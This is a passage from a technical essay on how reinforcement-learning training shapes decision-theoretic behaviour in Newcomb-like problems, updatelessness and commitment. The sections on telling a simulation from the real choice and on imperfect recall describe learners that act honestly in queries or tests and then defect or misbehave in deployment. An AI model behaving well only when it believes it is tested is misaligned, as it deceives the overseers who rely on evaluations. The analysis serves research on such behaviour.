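A predictor without access to the weights can still keep a record of the network's choices. Suppose it fills the box with probability *m*, and after each trial moves *m* a fifth of the way towards 1 if the network one-boxed and towards 0 if it two-boxed. One-boxing instead of two-boxing then raises the chance of a full box by 0.2 in the next trial, 0.16 in the one after, 0.128 in the one after that, and so on. Over a long lifetime these increases add up to nearly 1. Since a full box is worth 10, one-boxing loses 5 in the current trial but gains nearly 10 over later ones.

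The record is part of the environment's state, so this is an ordinary decision process, and the standard estimate includes every effect of the choice even if the network has no memory. In the last trial of a lifetime the push is −5, because no later box depends on the choice. In earlier trials, one-boxing still loses 5 immediately, but it gains 4.9 later if three trials remain and 5.9 if four remain. In a lifetime of ten trials, training therefore favours one-boxing in the first six and two-boxing in the last four.

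The two-boxing does not spread any further back, because a full box adds 10 to tomorrow's reward whichever choice the network makes tomorrow. When the predictor reads the weights, one-boxing can give way to two-boxing on every trial back to the first.

In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing if Newcomb's problem repeats, because one-boxing earns more money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, and it converges even though that belief is physically false. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent. Kosoy replied that the agent converges to one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's choices, but to two-boxing if the predictor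 only analyses the agent's source code.

Kosoy's distinction fits the calculations better than the original claim about any algorithm. Bell and colleagues' theorem shows that a value learner cannot converge to one-boxing if it keeps exploring while a predictor reads its action probabilities. But if the predictor also knows the random seed, it can foresee each action by analysing the code, and the learner then one-boxes.

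Demski continued the argument with the example of an agent that cares little about the future. If each trial counts half as much as the one before, one-boxing against the record-keeping predictor gains the agent only 1.7 later, so it two-boxes. It might still wish it were the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy replied that the agent prefers a short-term gain and gets it. Kosoy is right for a predictor that starts from a fixed guess and learns only from choices, because two-boxing maximises the discounted return.

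Demski then imagined a predictor that gets even the first trial right by reasoning about the agent's code before play begins. A one-boxer earns more against that predictor from the first trial onwards, so no discount rate justifies two-boxing. Demski and Kosoy were by now discussing different kinds of access, and they disagreed partly about which kind a good learner should be able to handle. Kosoy doubted that every such problem is a fair test. Kosoy expected an agent to make a binding commitment whenever it could make one that the predictor would see, and proposed that commitments should expire after some finite time. Demski worried that a learner would commit itself to something foolish before it knew enough.

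Kosoy also remarked that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities is an especially hard case, because the agent can hardly learn from experience that the predictor is doing this. That seems right for a learner whose probabilities stay constant, but not for one that can compare blocks of trials in which its probabilities differed.

### Running the network

The simplest way to forecast what a network will do is to run it. Suppose the predictor gives the network the same input as in the real trial, samples one action, and fills the box if that action is one-boxing. The box is full with probability *p*, as before. But the weights' influence on the prediction is no longer invisible to training. The prediction is now an action of the network, and the outer loop can score it like any other action.

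If the training code records the simulated choice as a step in the network's episode, the gradient estimate credits that choice with the return that followed. On average, trials earn 10 more when the simulated network one-boxes than when it two-boxes, and 5 less when the real network one-boxes than when it two-boxes. The same weights produce both choices, so the two effects add up to +5, which is the full gradient. If the code doesn't record the simulated choice, only the −5 remains. In practice, the result may depend on whether a predictor's calls to a model end up in the training data.

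*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) develops this idea for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the best response to it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has committed to the best policy given how the follower will respond. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is the leader and the predictor is a follower whose goal is to forecast correctly.

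Gerstgrasser and Parkes's method applies to any follower that learns about the leader only through queries, which present an observation and record the action the leader takes. Each training episode begins with these queries, for which the leader receives no reward. The leader then plays the actual game against the follower's response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that the leader faces an ordinary, if partially observed, decision process when its episode includes both the queries and the game. The method doesn't cover a follower that computes its response directly from the leader's weights, because the leader then takes no query actions that the episode could include.

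They also prove that, without the queries, neither tabular Q-learning nor policy gradient can learn the leader's best policy in one game they construct, if the follower responds to the policy immediately. The problem is broader than the missing +10 in Newcomb's problem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader may do best by threatening to punish defection. If the threat works, the follower never defects, so the leader never carries out the punishment and training cannot reinforce it. Queries solve this by asking the leader what it would do after a defection.

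Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with ten rounds per episode and players that remember only the previous round. Five queries covered every situation the leader could be in. Training succeeded when the leader's episode included the queries. When the researchers hid the queries, reinforcement learning failed across the learning rates and algorithms they tried, but evolution strategies still learned. This pattern matches the calculations for Newcomb's problem.

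To make this efficient, they first trained a follower against randomly chosen leaders until it could respond well to any set of answers, so it did not have to learn from scratch each time the leader changed. On twelve repeated two-player games, the combined training took about 50,000 steps to converge. Balaguer and colleagues reported similar rewards from an earlier evolutionary method after 1.28 billion steps, but they published no learning curves, so their method may have reached those rewards much sooner.

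Counting the queries is not enough if too little of the reward reaches them. If the outer loop discounts each action's future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, a simulated choice made six steps before the payoff receives a push of 5.3, just enough to outweigh the −5 for the real choice. At seven steps the push falls to 4.8, and training favours two-boxing again. Gerstgrasser and Parkes name long episodes with rare rewards as a drawback of this approach.

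### Telling a simulation from the real choice

Counted runs restore the push towards one-boxing only if the network behaves the same way in the simulation as in reality. If it one-boxes with probability *s* in the simulation and *r* in the real trial, its return is 5 + 10*s* − 5*r*. A network that can tell the two situations apart does best with *s* = 1 and *r* = 0, which earns 15 per trial. The gradient estimate is accurate, so it pushes such a network towards this policy, which deceives the predictor.

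Even a slight ability to distinguish the situations can grow quickly. Suppose the network has one adjustable preference for one-boxing in general and a second for one-boxing more in simulations than in reality. At *s* = *r* = 0.5, training pushes the first in proportion to 10 − 5 = 5 and the second in proportion to 10 + 5 = 15, so the second strengthens three times as fast.

In their experiments, Gerstgrasser and Parkes added a single bit to the leader's observation that was 0 during the five queries and 1 afterwards. The leader learned to answer the queries as if it were playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The follower responded by cooperating, and the leader then defected throughout the actual game, earning a much higher reward than it could earn honestly. They note that a network could extract the same bit from a step counter,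 and that a recurrent network could easily learn to keep such a counter itself.

Inner learners are especially prone to this because they work by remembering what has happened. If the simulated trial stays in the context, the learner can see in the real trial that a simulation has just taken place. To prevent this, the trainer would have to run the simulation on a copy of the context and then discard the copy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes recommend resetting a leader's internal state between queries for this reason, and mention a penalty for behaving differently as an alternative.

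### Choosing while unsure which copy one is

Philosophers arrived at the arithmetic of counted runs from a different starting point. If a predictor works by simulation, an agent facing the two boxes might wonder whether it is real or simulated. Scott Aaronson and others have suggested since 2005 that this uncertainty could lead even a causal decision theorist to take only one box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) worked out how far the idea extends.

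With the original amounts, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. With payoffs of 10 and 5, the advantage is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The agent makes two choices per trial, one simulated and one real, so the total advantage is 2 × 2.5 = 5, which is the +5 in the table.

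The probabilities are harder to assign when the number of simulations varies. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent in 60% of trials and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. One-boxing is the better policy by 1 unit per trial. Each trial has one real choice and, on average, 0.6 simulated ones. Generalised thirding assigns each situation a probability proportional to how often the agent expects to be in it, so the probability of being simulated is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then 3.75 − 3.125 = 0.625. A rival rule, halfing, keeps the probability of a simulation trial at 0.6 and divides it evenly between the real and simulated copies. The probability of being simulated is then 0.3, which gives one-boxing a causal advantage of −0.5.

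An outer loop that sums its updates over all recorded steps weights each situation by how often it occurs, just as generalised thirding does. This weighting comes from the trainer's record, so the network does not need any beliefs about being simulated.

Cooper and colleagues also discuss a predictor that runs the code once and reads off the probabilities without sampling an action, so there is no simulated choice that the agent could be making. They tried giving the agent causal influence over the forecast in a way that respects this, but found the resulting recommendations neither intuitive nor compatible with the ex ante optimal policy. Treating the predictor as if it sampled does work. A predictor that reads *p* and fills the box with probability *p* behaves just like one that samples a single action. They show that this substitution is exact when the forecast depends on the policy through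 a polynomial with non-negative coefficients, and that samples can approximate any continuous dependence arbitrarily closely. A trainer could also replace a predictor that reads probabilities with one that samples, and then count the samples.

Such methods cannot handle forecasts that change abruptly. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if *p* is at least 0.9. The best policy is *p* = 0.9, which earns 5 + 10 − 4.5 = 10.5. But the true gradient is −5 everywhere except at the jump, so a network that starts at *p* = 0.5 will drift towards two-boxing even if the outer loop includes the environment term. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own approach, in which discontinuous forecasts leave some problems with no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities that always makes causal choice compatible with the best policy.

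### Where a complete gradient can still stop

An agent that cannot tell a simulation from reality, or remember whether it has already been through one, has what game theorists call imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that, for such agents, the equilibria of causal choice with generalised thirding are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points of ex ante expected utility. A policy is such an equilibrium if the agent never gains by changing a single choice while all its other choices follow the policy. At a KKT point, no small shift in the action probabilities improves expected utility to first order, so a gradient method has no direction to move in.

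The proof uses the relation that gave 2 × 2.5 = 5 above. For each action, the rate at which ex ante utility rises with the action's probability equals the action's causal expected utility multiplied by the expected number of times the agent has to choose. Comparing single actions causally is therefore equivalent to following the gradient of the whole policy, provided that the count includes every copy of the agent.

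Every ex ante optimal policy is a KKT point, but not every KKT point is an ex ante optimal policy. For example, suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the network three times and fills the box if at least two runs one-box. The probability of a full box is then 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the slope of the expected return is 60*p*(1 − *p*) − 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected return | Slope |
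|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.09 | 4.78 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | +10 |
| 0.91 | 10.22 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −5 |

The best policy one-boxes 91% of the time, but a network that starts below 9% will move towards constant two-boxing, even with the complete gradient. When nearly every run two-boxes, a single vote for one-boxing almost never changes the majority, so it just gives up the second box. The causal equilibria are at one-boxing probabilities of 0, 0.09 and 0.91, and the middle one is the worst policy of all. Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where one twin's cooperation depends on the majority of three sampled choices. The causal equilibria there are at cooperation probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.88, with the lowest expected utility at 0.36 and the highest at 0.88.

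A KKT point may not even be a local optimum. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper, a forgetful player earns 5 only by going left on one visit and right on another, and can also choose a centre option that earns nothing. Assuming the player gets a later decision right, the expected utility is 5 times the probability of left times the probability of right, so the best policy mixes the two evenly and earns 1.25. A player who always chooses centre gains nothing by changing one choice. Moving 5% of the probability to left and 5% to right would earn 0.0125, but because this gain requires both changes, the slope is zero when the player always chooses centre.

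Finding the best policy is hard in general. Even deciding whether some policy can reach a given expected utility is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an approximate causal equilibrium can be found in polynomial time if moderate precision is enough, whereas approximating the best achievable utility remains hard at the same precision. The paper also extends the theory to several players, which matters if the predictor has goals of its own. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies from which no player gains by switching alone. In the paper's example, a penalty taker has to choose a side twice, forgets the first choice, and can score only if both choices agree.

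*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how often gradient methods stop at a bad point. It compares algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of decision points and outcomes. One group of problems models testing an AI agent in simulations that it cannot distinguish from deployment. The paper cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected the tests, as a warning of what happens when an agent can tell the difference.

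In their simplest example, an agent earns 10 for bad behaviour in deployment and 1 for good behaviour. Before deployment, the tester simulates the agent with probability 0.8 and, if it does, simulates it a second time with probability 0.8. The agent earns nothing if it misbehaves in any simulation. Always misbehaving earns 2 on average, and always behaving well earns 1. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43 on average. Constant misbehaviour is a KKT point here too, but only agents that start with less than a 2% chance of behaving well end up always misbehaving.

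The larger simulation problems also look benign. On each of them, every gradient-based method reached the same value, which was the true optimum wherever Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best solution, finished in time. On randomly generated problems, the methods fell short. For one with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.53, while the other methods typically ended at 0.49 or 0.50. In another family of problems, constructed for this purpose, nearly every random starting point leads to a poor result. With one choice of parameters, about 95% lead to a value of 0.1 when 8.1 is available.

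The main finding is that regret matching usually converged much faster than projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. Regret matching gives each action a probability proportional to how much better it would have done so far. One variant, RM+, achieved the best value found by any method on 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. All these algorithms calculated exact gradients from a complete description of the problem and adjusted a table of probabilities. An outer loop that trains a network has only sampled lifetimes, and it starts from whatever the network already does.

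## Which behaviours count as updateless or committed

A network that one-boxes throughout training may do so because it has calculated that this is the best policy, or because training has made one-boxing so probable that no calculation is needed. Researchers can distinguish these two networks by changing the problem, but not from their one-boxing in training alone. Both show commitment-like behaviour, since they keep to an act that is rewarded because it was predictable. Updatelessness is narrower, since it requires the learner to follow the policy that was best in advance even after an observation that favours another act.

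### Four procedures that one-box

Suppose again that the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 5, and the predictor computes the network's probability of one-boxing, *p*, from the weights and the context. At least four inner procedures would one-box.

A planner calculates what each policy would earn, given how the predictor responds, and follows the best one. A reflex one-boxes regardless of its context. A value learner estimates the value of each action from experience, but its weights add an internal bonus to the reward for one-boxing. With a bonus of 6, it compares 10*p* + 6 for one-boxing with 10*p* + 5 for two-boxing, so one-boxing is always ahead by 1. Evolution may have done something similar to people who feel bad when they break a promise. A habit repeats whichever action is most common in its context, and it one-boxes because the weights made one-boxing its first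 choice.

The table gives each procedure's choice when an experimenter changes one feature of the problem.

| Procedure | Transparent box holds 8 | Transparent box holds 12 | A fair coin fills the opaque box | Predictor is 60% accurate | Context shows mostly two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | One box | Both | Both | Both | One box |
| Reflex | One box | One box | One box | One box | One box |
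| Value learner with a bonus of 6 | Both | Both | One box | One box | One box |
| Habit | One box | One box | One box | One box | Both |

With *s* in the transparent box, a policy earns *s* + (10 − *s*)*p*, so the planner keeps one-boxing until *s* exceeds 10. The value learner switches to two-boxing once *s* exceeds its bonus of 6, because it compares the actions at the same *p* and ignores the predictor's response. The two therefore act differently when *s* is between 6 and 10.

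If a coin flip decides whether the opaque box is filled, one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 10, and only the planner switches to two-boxing. The planner also switches when the predictor reads the policy with 60% accuracy, because always one-boxing then earns 6 on average and always two-boxing earns 9. For the last column, the experimenter forces eight two-boxing trials that pay 5 each and two one-boxing trials that pay 10 each, then lets the network choose. The habit repeats the more frequent choice and takes both boxes. The value learner takes one box because its estimates, bonus included, are 16 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

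These tests can mislead in two ways. A planner that hasn't noticed the change will look like it is acting on reflex, so the experimenter also needs a control task in which the same change matters but no predictor is involved. A large network can also store many reflexes, one for each situation in training. A comment under Wei Dai's original proposal for updateless decision theory describes the extreme case, an agent that returns whatever its creator would have entered in a giant table of optimal outputs. On every input in the table, this agent behaves exactly like a planner. The experimenter therefore has to test the network in situations that were not in training but whose rules it can work out from context.

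Ordinary training favours some of the four procedures over others. Against a predictor that reads action probabilities, the standard estimator can support one-boxing only in a learner whose later choices depend on its earlier ones. This is true of a learner acting from habit but not of a planner, so if a network with memory still one-boxes after such training, habit is the more likely explanation.

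### When the learner can see what the predictor did

In the original Newcomb's problem, the learner observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so a planner might pass every test in the table and still update on its observations. Three other problems can test whether it does. In each, *r* is the probability that the learner performs the act that lowers its reward once it is in a position to do so, and the predictor computes *r* from the weights. Each lifetime contains one trial.

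In transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the large box with probability *r*, the probability that the learner takes only that box on seeing it full. A learner that finds the large box empty takes the 5. Its expected return is

*r*[10*r* + 15(1 − *r*)] + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 + 10*r* − 5*r*²,

which rises from 5 at *r* = 0 to 10 at *r* = 1. Full maximisation of the outer objective therefore favours leaving the 5 behind. The standard estimator compares 10 with 15 in the trials where the box is full, and pushes *r* down. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice here. He grants that people who take one box usually leave richer.

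In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert who can pay only after reaching town. The driver gives the lift only if the traveller will pay. If the rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment is 100, a traveller who pays with probability *r* has an expected return of *r*(1,000 − 100*r*), which is 0 for one who never pays and 900 for one who always does. In town, however, the rescue has already happened and paying only loses 100, so the estimator favours keeping the money.

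The philosopher David Gauthier (1994) describes a case with the same structure in *Assure and Threaten*. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The farmer with the later crop will help with the earlier harvest only if the other will help in return. But the other farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once the early harvest is in, that farmer gains nothing by returning the help.

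Counterfactual mugging is the hardest case. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100. On heads it pays $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Nesov adds that the agent hears of the game only after the toss and will never meet Omega again. The value in advance of a policy of paying is

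½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950.

Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −100. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing at that point, although both would have endorsed the deal before the coin toss.

Over ten lifetimes with five heads and five tails, a learner that pays earns 5 × 10,000 − 5 × 100 = 49,500 and one that refuses earns nothing, so the outer loop's full objective favours paying. But the network acts only on tails, where paying always loses 100, so the standard estimate is −50 per unit of *r*. A predictor that knows the random seed changed the estimate in the original Newcomb's problem, but it does not here, because on heads the network makes no choice that the estimator could credit with the 10,000. If Omega predicts by running the network and the training code counts that run as a step, the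 estimator does credit the simulated choice, and the estimate becomes +4,950.

| Problem | Expected return | Standard estimate | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | 5 + 10*r* − 5*r*² | −5*r* | 10 − 10*r* |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 1,000*r* − 100*r*² | −100*r* | 1,000 − 200*r* |
| Counterfactual mugging | 4,950*r* | −50 | 4,950 |

In the first two problems, the standard estimate is zero at *r* = 0 because a learner that never keeps its side of the bargain never sees a full box or reaches town. Its training therefore includes no examples of the choice.

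### What an updateless learner can still learn

The word "updateless" suggests an agent that ignores evidence, but Dai's proposal does not work that way. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and has to return an output. S keeps a fixed list of programs that might describe its world. For each possible output *a*, it works out how all of them would run if S returned *a* on input X, and it picks the output that maximises

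Σ P(*w*) U(*w*, *a*),

where *w* ranges over the programs, P is the probability that S gave each of them at the start and U is the utility of how it runs.

S never changes these probabilities. It can ignore any program that never runs S on X and does not depend on S's answer to X, because that program adds the same amount to the sum whatever S returns. If every program in which X does not occur is of this type, the best output is the one a Bayesian would choose after updating on X. The two choices can differ only when some program in which X does not occur depends on what S returns on X.

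Dai's model of the mugging contains such a dependence, because the program for the winning side of the coin includes a call that predicts what S returns on the losing side. If S starts with a balance of 100, an agent that pays ends with 0 or 10,100, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses ends with 100 either way, so the average difference is again 4,950.

Dai's second example involves only ordinary learning. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the colour of each ball as it is drawn. After one red ball, four of the remaining nine are red, so the best prediction is a 4/9 chance that the next ball is red. The policy with the best average score over all orders of drawing makes these predictions, so an agent that follows it learns from every draw. Researchers have used bandit tasks to show that meta-trained networks are nearly Bayes-optimal. In these tasks, as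 with the urn, no reward depends on a prediction of what the network would do in other situations, so updateless and Bayesian learners would behave identically.

An updateless inner learner may therefore use its context to find out the payoffs, which task it faces, whether a predictor is present and how accurate it is. For example, suppose the transparent box holds 5 in half of all lifetimes and 12 in the other half, and the context shows which. On average, always one-boxing earns 10 per trial, always two-boxing earns 8.5, and one-boxing only when the box holds 5 earns 11. The best policy in advance therefore requires the learner to use its context to find out how much the box holds.

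The learner must not change its choice because of an observation that only shows how the prediction turned out, such as a full box, the arrival in town or the coin on tails. The predictor forecast what the learner would do on making exactly that observation. If the observation leads the learner to take both boxes, the predictor has already allowed for that.

Some observations do both jobs. Suppose that in half of all lifetimes a predictor fills the large transparent box as before, while in the other half a fair coin does, and the learner cannot tell which it is in. The average return is then

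½(5 + 10*r* − 5*r*²) + ½(10 − 2.5*r*),

which is highest at *r* = 0.75. The best policy leaves the 5 behind three times out of four, a compromise between the lifetimes in which restraint fills the box and those in which it achieves nothing.

### In advance of what?

An agent that follows the policy that was best in advance needs a set of possibilities to judge policies against. In Dai's design, the programmer supplies this set by listing the programs and preferences that S starts with. A meta-trained network has only the distribution of lifetimes it was trained on, so the policy that was best in advance is the one with the highest average return over that distribution.

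The mix of predictors in training determines which act counts as updateless. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which asks for nothing and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If a fraction *m* of lifetimes contain No-mega and the rest contain Omega, a policy of paying Omega earns an average of $4,950(1 − *m*) and a policy of refusing earns $10,000*m*. Paying is the better policy when *m* is below about 0.33.

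| Share of lifetimes with No-mega | Average from paying Omega | Average from refusing Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3,960 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,475 | 5,000 |

Two networks could thus face the same Omega, see the same tails result and make opposite choices, yet both be updateless with respect to their own training. Other commenters objected that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is no longer a serious possibility. An updateless agent cannot rely on this objection, because No-mega rewards how it would answer Omega even in lifetimes where Omega never comes. People's intuitions also seem to depend on the environment they assume. LessWrong's entry on the mugging reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these problems, that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly.

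If a predictor appears in no training lifetime, and no predictor in training forecasts how the network would treat it, then the network's response to it has no effect on the outer objective. Neither the standard gradient nor the full gradient depends on that response. It is determined by how the weights happen to generalise to a new situation, and can't be predicted from the selection argument.

A reflex trained on Omega might well pay any stranger who asks for $100. A network trained only on boxes with no predictor has learned to take everything on the table, and would probably do so in transparent Newcomb too. A planner has the best chance of adapting to a new problem, since it can read the new rules in its context and recalculate. But it must also weigh the new predictor against others that might exist, and how much weight it gives each one depends on how it generalises from training,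 so two planners with identical training returns could treat the same new predictor differently.

### Keeping a commitment after its reason has gone

Philosophers have approached these questions by studying promises and plans. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, starts with Ulysses, who wants to sail past the Sirens but expects to change his mind when he hears them. A myopic chooser plans to sail past and then abandons the plan. A sophisticated chooser predicts that he would abandon it, so he has himself tied to the mast. McClennen regards such arrangements as second best because they use resources and restrict freedom.

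Both choosers accept what McClennen calls separability. At any point in a sequence of choices, a separable agent does what it would do if the remaining choices were a problem with no history. A resolute chooser rejects this condition and carries out the plan because it adopted the plan.

Separability gives two further tests for a network. The first shows the network a full large box and a small box containing 5, once after a predictor has read its weights and once with no predictor involved. The remaining options are the same in both cases, so a separable learner makes the same choice. An updateless planner takes only the large box after the prediction and both boxes otherwise. The second test lets the network pay a fee of 1 before the prediction to lock in its later choice. A sophisticated learner that expects to take both boxes accepts, and earns 9 instead of 5. An updateless learner declines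 the lock and earns 10.

*McClennen on Resolute Choice* reads McClennen as defending resolve only for plans that the agent can justify both when planning and when acting. Gauthier has a similar rule, that it is rational to keep an assurance if keeping it leaves the agent better off than giving none would have. He applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a donor pays a million dollars at midnight to anyone who then sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day's illness, and the money arrives whether or not the person drinks. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, but Gauthier thinks it would be rational because a person who is rich and ill for a day is better off than someone who could never form the intention.

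Under Gauthier's rule, the learner should keep its commitment in transparent Newcomb, where it gets 10 instead of 5, and in the hitchhiker problem, where it gets 900 instead of nothing. But in counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, paying leaves the learner 100 worse off than if it had made no commitment, so the rule lets it refuse. Counterfactual mugging therefore distinguishes Gauthier's kind of commitment from full updatelessness.

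Gauthier discusses a case of the same kind. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to a farmer. Exchanging help is worth 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4, and the farmer learns which only after receiving help. In the unlucky case, the rule releases the farmer from the promise. The neighbour foresees this and values the deal at 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is less than the 9 the neighbour gets from working alone, so the neighbour refuses. The farmer gets 5, although an unconditional promise would have been worth 6.4.

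Gauthier once held that one should carry out any commitment that it was rational to make, a view that matches full maximisation of the outer objective. He gave it up because of threats. Suppose a threat has a 0.99 probability of succeeding and gaining 10, but carrying it out after it fails loses 500. Its expected value in advance is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9, so the outer objective favours a learner that makes the threat and would carry it out. Gauthier came to think that nobody could rationally carry out such a threat after it had failed. He allows for policies that cover a series of threats or promises, in which one loss is acceptable if the policy as a whole is still beneficial. Nesov's mugging is not part of such a series, because the deal never recurs.

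Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes the central objection to all such views, which is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other responds by becoming someone who ignores threats. This works until the first person, in a careless moment, threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, but later retreated to the view that one should keep a disposition only if acquiring it has made one's life go better. Parfit replies by supposing that the disposition had earlier saved the victim's life and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has then made the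 victim's life go better, yet dying over a coconut still looks absurd.

Parfit considers weakening the claim further, so that one should act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. This handles the coconut case, but it also permits people to break any promise they can break secretly once they have collected the benefit. The driver in the desert would then have no reason to stop.

Parfit's case is a strong objection to a theory of rationality. It is a much weaker objection to the selection argument, which is a prediction about what training produces and does not require the resulting acts to be rational. Parfit agrees that self-interest recommends acquiring a beneficial disposition if one can. An outer loop that maximised the full objective would select dispositions by their returns, whether or not the individual acts were rational.

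The objection does bear on how stable different inner procedures are. A reflex doesn't depend on reasoning, so no argument can change it. A learner that reasons about its options while it can see the full box has a sound argument for taking both, because the 5 is there and the prediction is over. It will leave the 5 only if its computation prevents this argument from determining the choice, and more capable reasoning within the lifetime does not obviously help with that.

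"The reason has gone" can also describe two situations. In the first, the predictor has stopped reading the learner's policy. The best policy in advance can include an exception for that case, provided that the exception doesn't worsen any earlier forecast. An updateless learner then takes both boxes, while a learner acting on reflex keeps taking one. In the second, the reason has gone only because the box is already full, and an exception for that case would have left the box empty. Parfit's coconut example is difficult because it resembles the second situation. Someone known to give in to disastrous threats invites them, and Gauthier points out that any such exception might have made the disposition to ignore threats less valuable in advance.

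### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

By the time a planner inside a network runs, tails is already in its context, but the planner has to evaluate policies as though it did not yet know this. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a way to do this for agents that learn by thinking. The agent runs a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. After f(n) of n steps, where f(n) might be log n, the agent uses the inductor's crude early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning the final beliefs into an action. Then it runs the inductor to the end and applies the rule.

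Suppose Omega's coin is a hard mathematical question, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. The agent's early beliefs give each answer a probability of about one half, so they select a policy of paying. Its final beliefs include the answer, but the agent can use them only as input to that policy. The method also handles Newcomb's problem when the predictor has less computing power than the agent. With enough thinking, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor has done and is tempted to take both boxes. If it chose its policy before it could work this out, and the predictor can work out that choice, it takes one box and finds it full.

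Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because everything depends on f, which sets when the agent chooses its policy. An agent that chooses too early relies on foolish beliefs, and one that chooses too late already knows how the coin landed. Martín Soto, commenting on the post, argues that no general solution exists, since choosing too early or too late just means having updated on too little or too much. The agent also can't change its policy once chosen, even if longer thought would reveal a better one.

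The method fails on the Troll Bridge problem for every f that keeps growing. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent is crossing as a random experiment. In a proof sketch he had not checked in detail, Demski argues that the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing leads to 0. From then on it would cross only as an experiment, and the resulting explosions would confirm its belief.

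In meta-training, the weights serve as the early beliefs. Training fixes them before any particular coin flip, and they determine how the network uses its context. A reflex or a stored table of responses needs no further separation between early and late knowledge, but an inner planner does because it calculates after the observation arrives.

The infra-Bayesian agent takes a different approach and keeps account of what an observation has ruled out. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the agent's beliefs consist of one or more pairs (λμ, *b*), in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ a weight and *b* an offset. A pair values a return function *g* at λE[*g*] + *b*, and the agent judges each policy by its worst pair. When it observes an event L, each pair changes to

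(λμL, *b* + λμ((1 − L)*g*)).

The first entry keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The second adds the expected return of all the other histories to the offset, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would discard that return.

Judging policies by the worst pair can also make the agent ignore evidence, for reasons unrelated to predictors. In one experiment, one arm of a bandit gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change at every step. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of 0.4, and would have done so whatever rewards the first arm had given. Such caution can greatly reduce reward. In another experiment, the better of two arms occasionally gave a loss of 1,000, but only in 1% of worlds. The agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 39.6,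 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew how rare the dangerous worlds were.

In simulations of Newcomb's problem averaged over 1,000 episodes, with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, the agent consistently chose the best policy. It switched from taking two boxes to taking one at a predictor accuracy of 0.55, as expected. At an accuracy of 0.9, for example, constant one-boxing earns 9 and constant two-boxing earns 2. The agent is a planner in the sense of the four procedures. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so its beliefs did not change and the special update did not contribute to its one-boxing.

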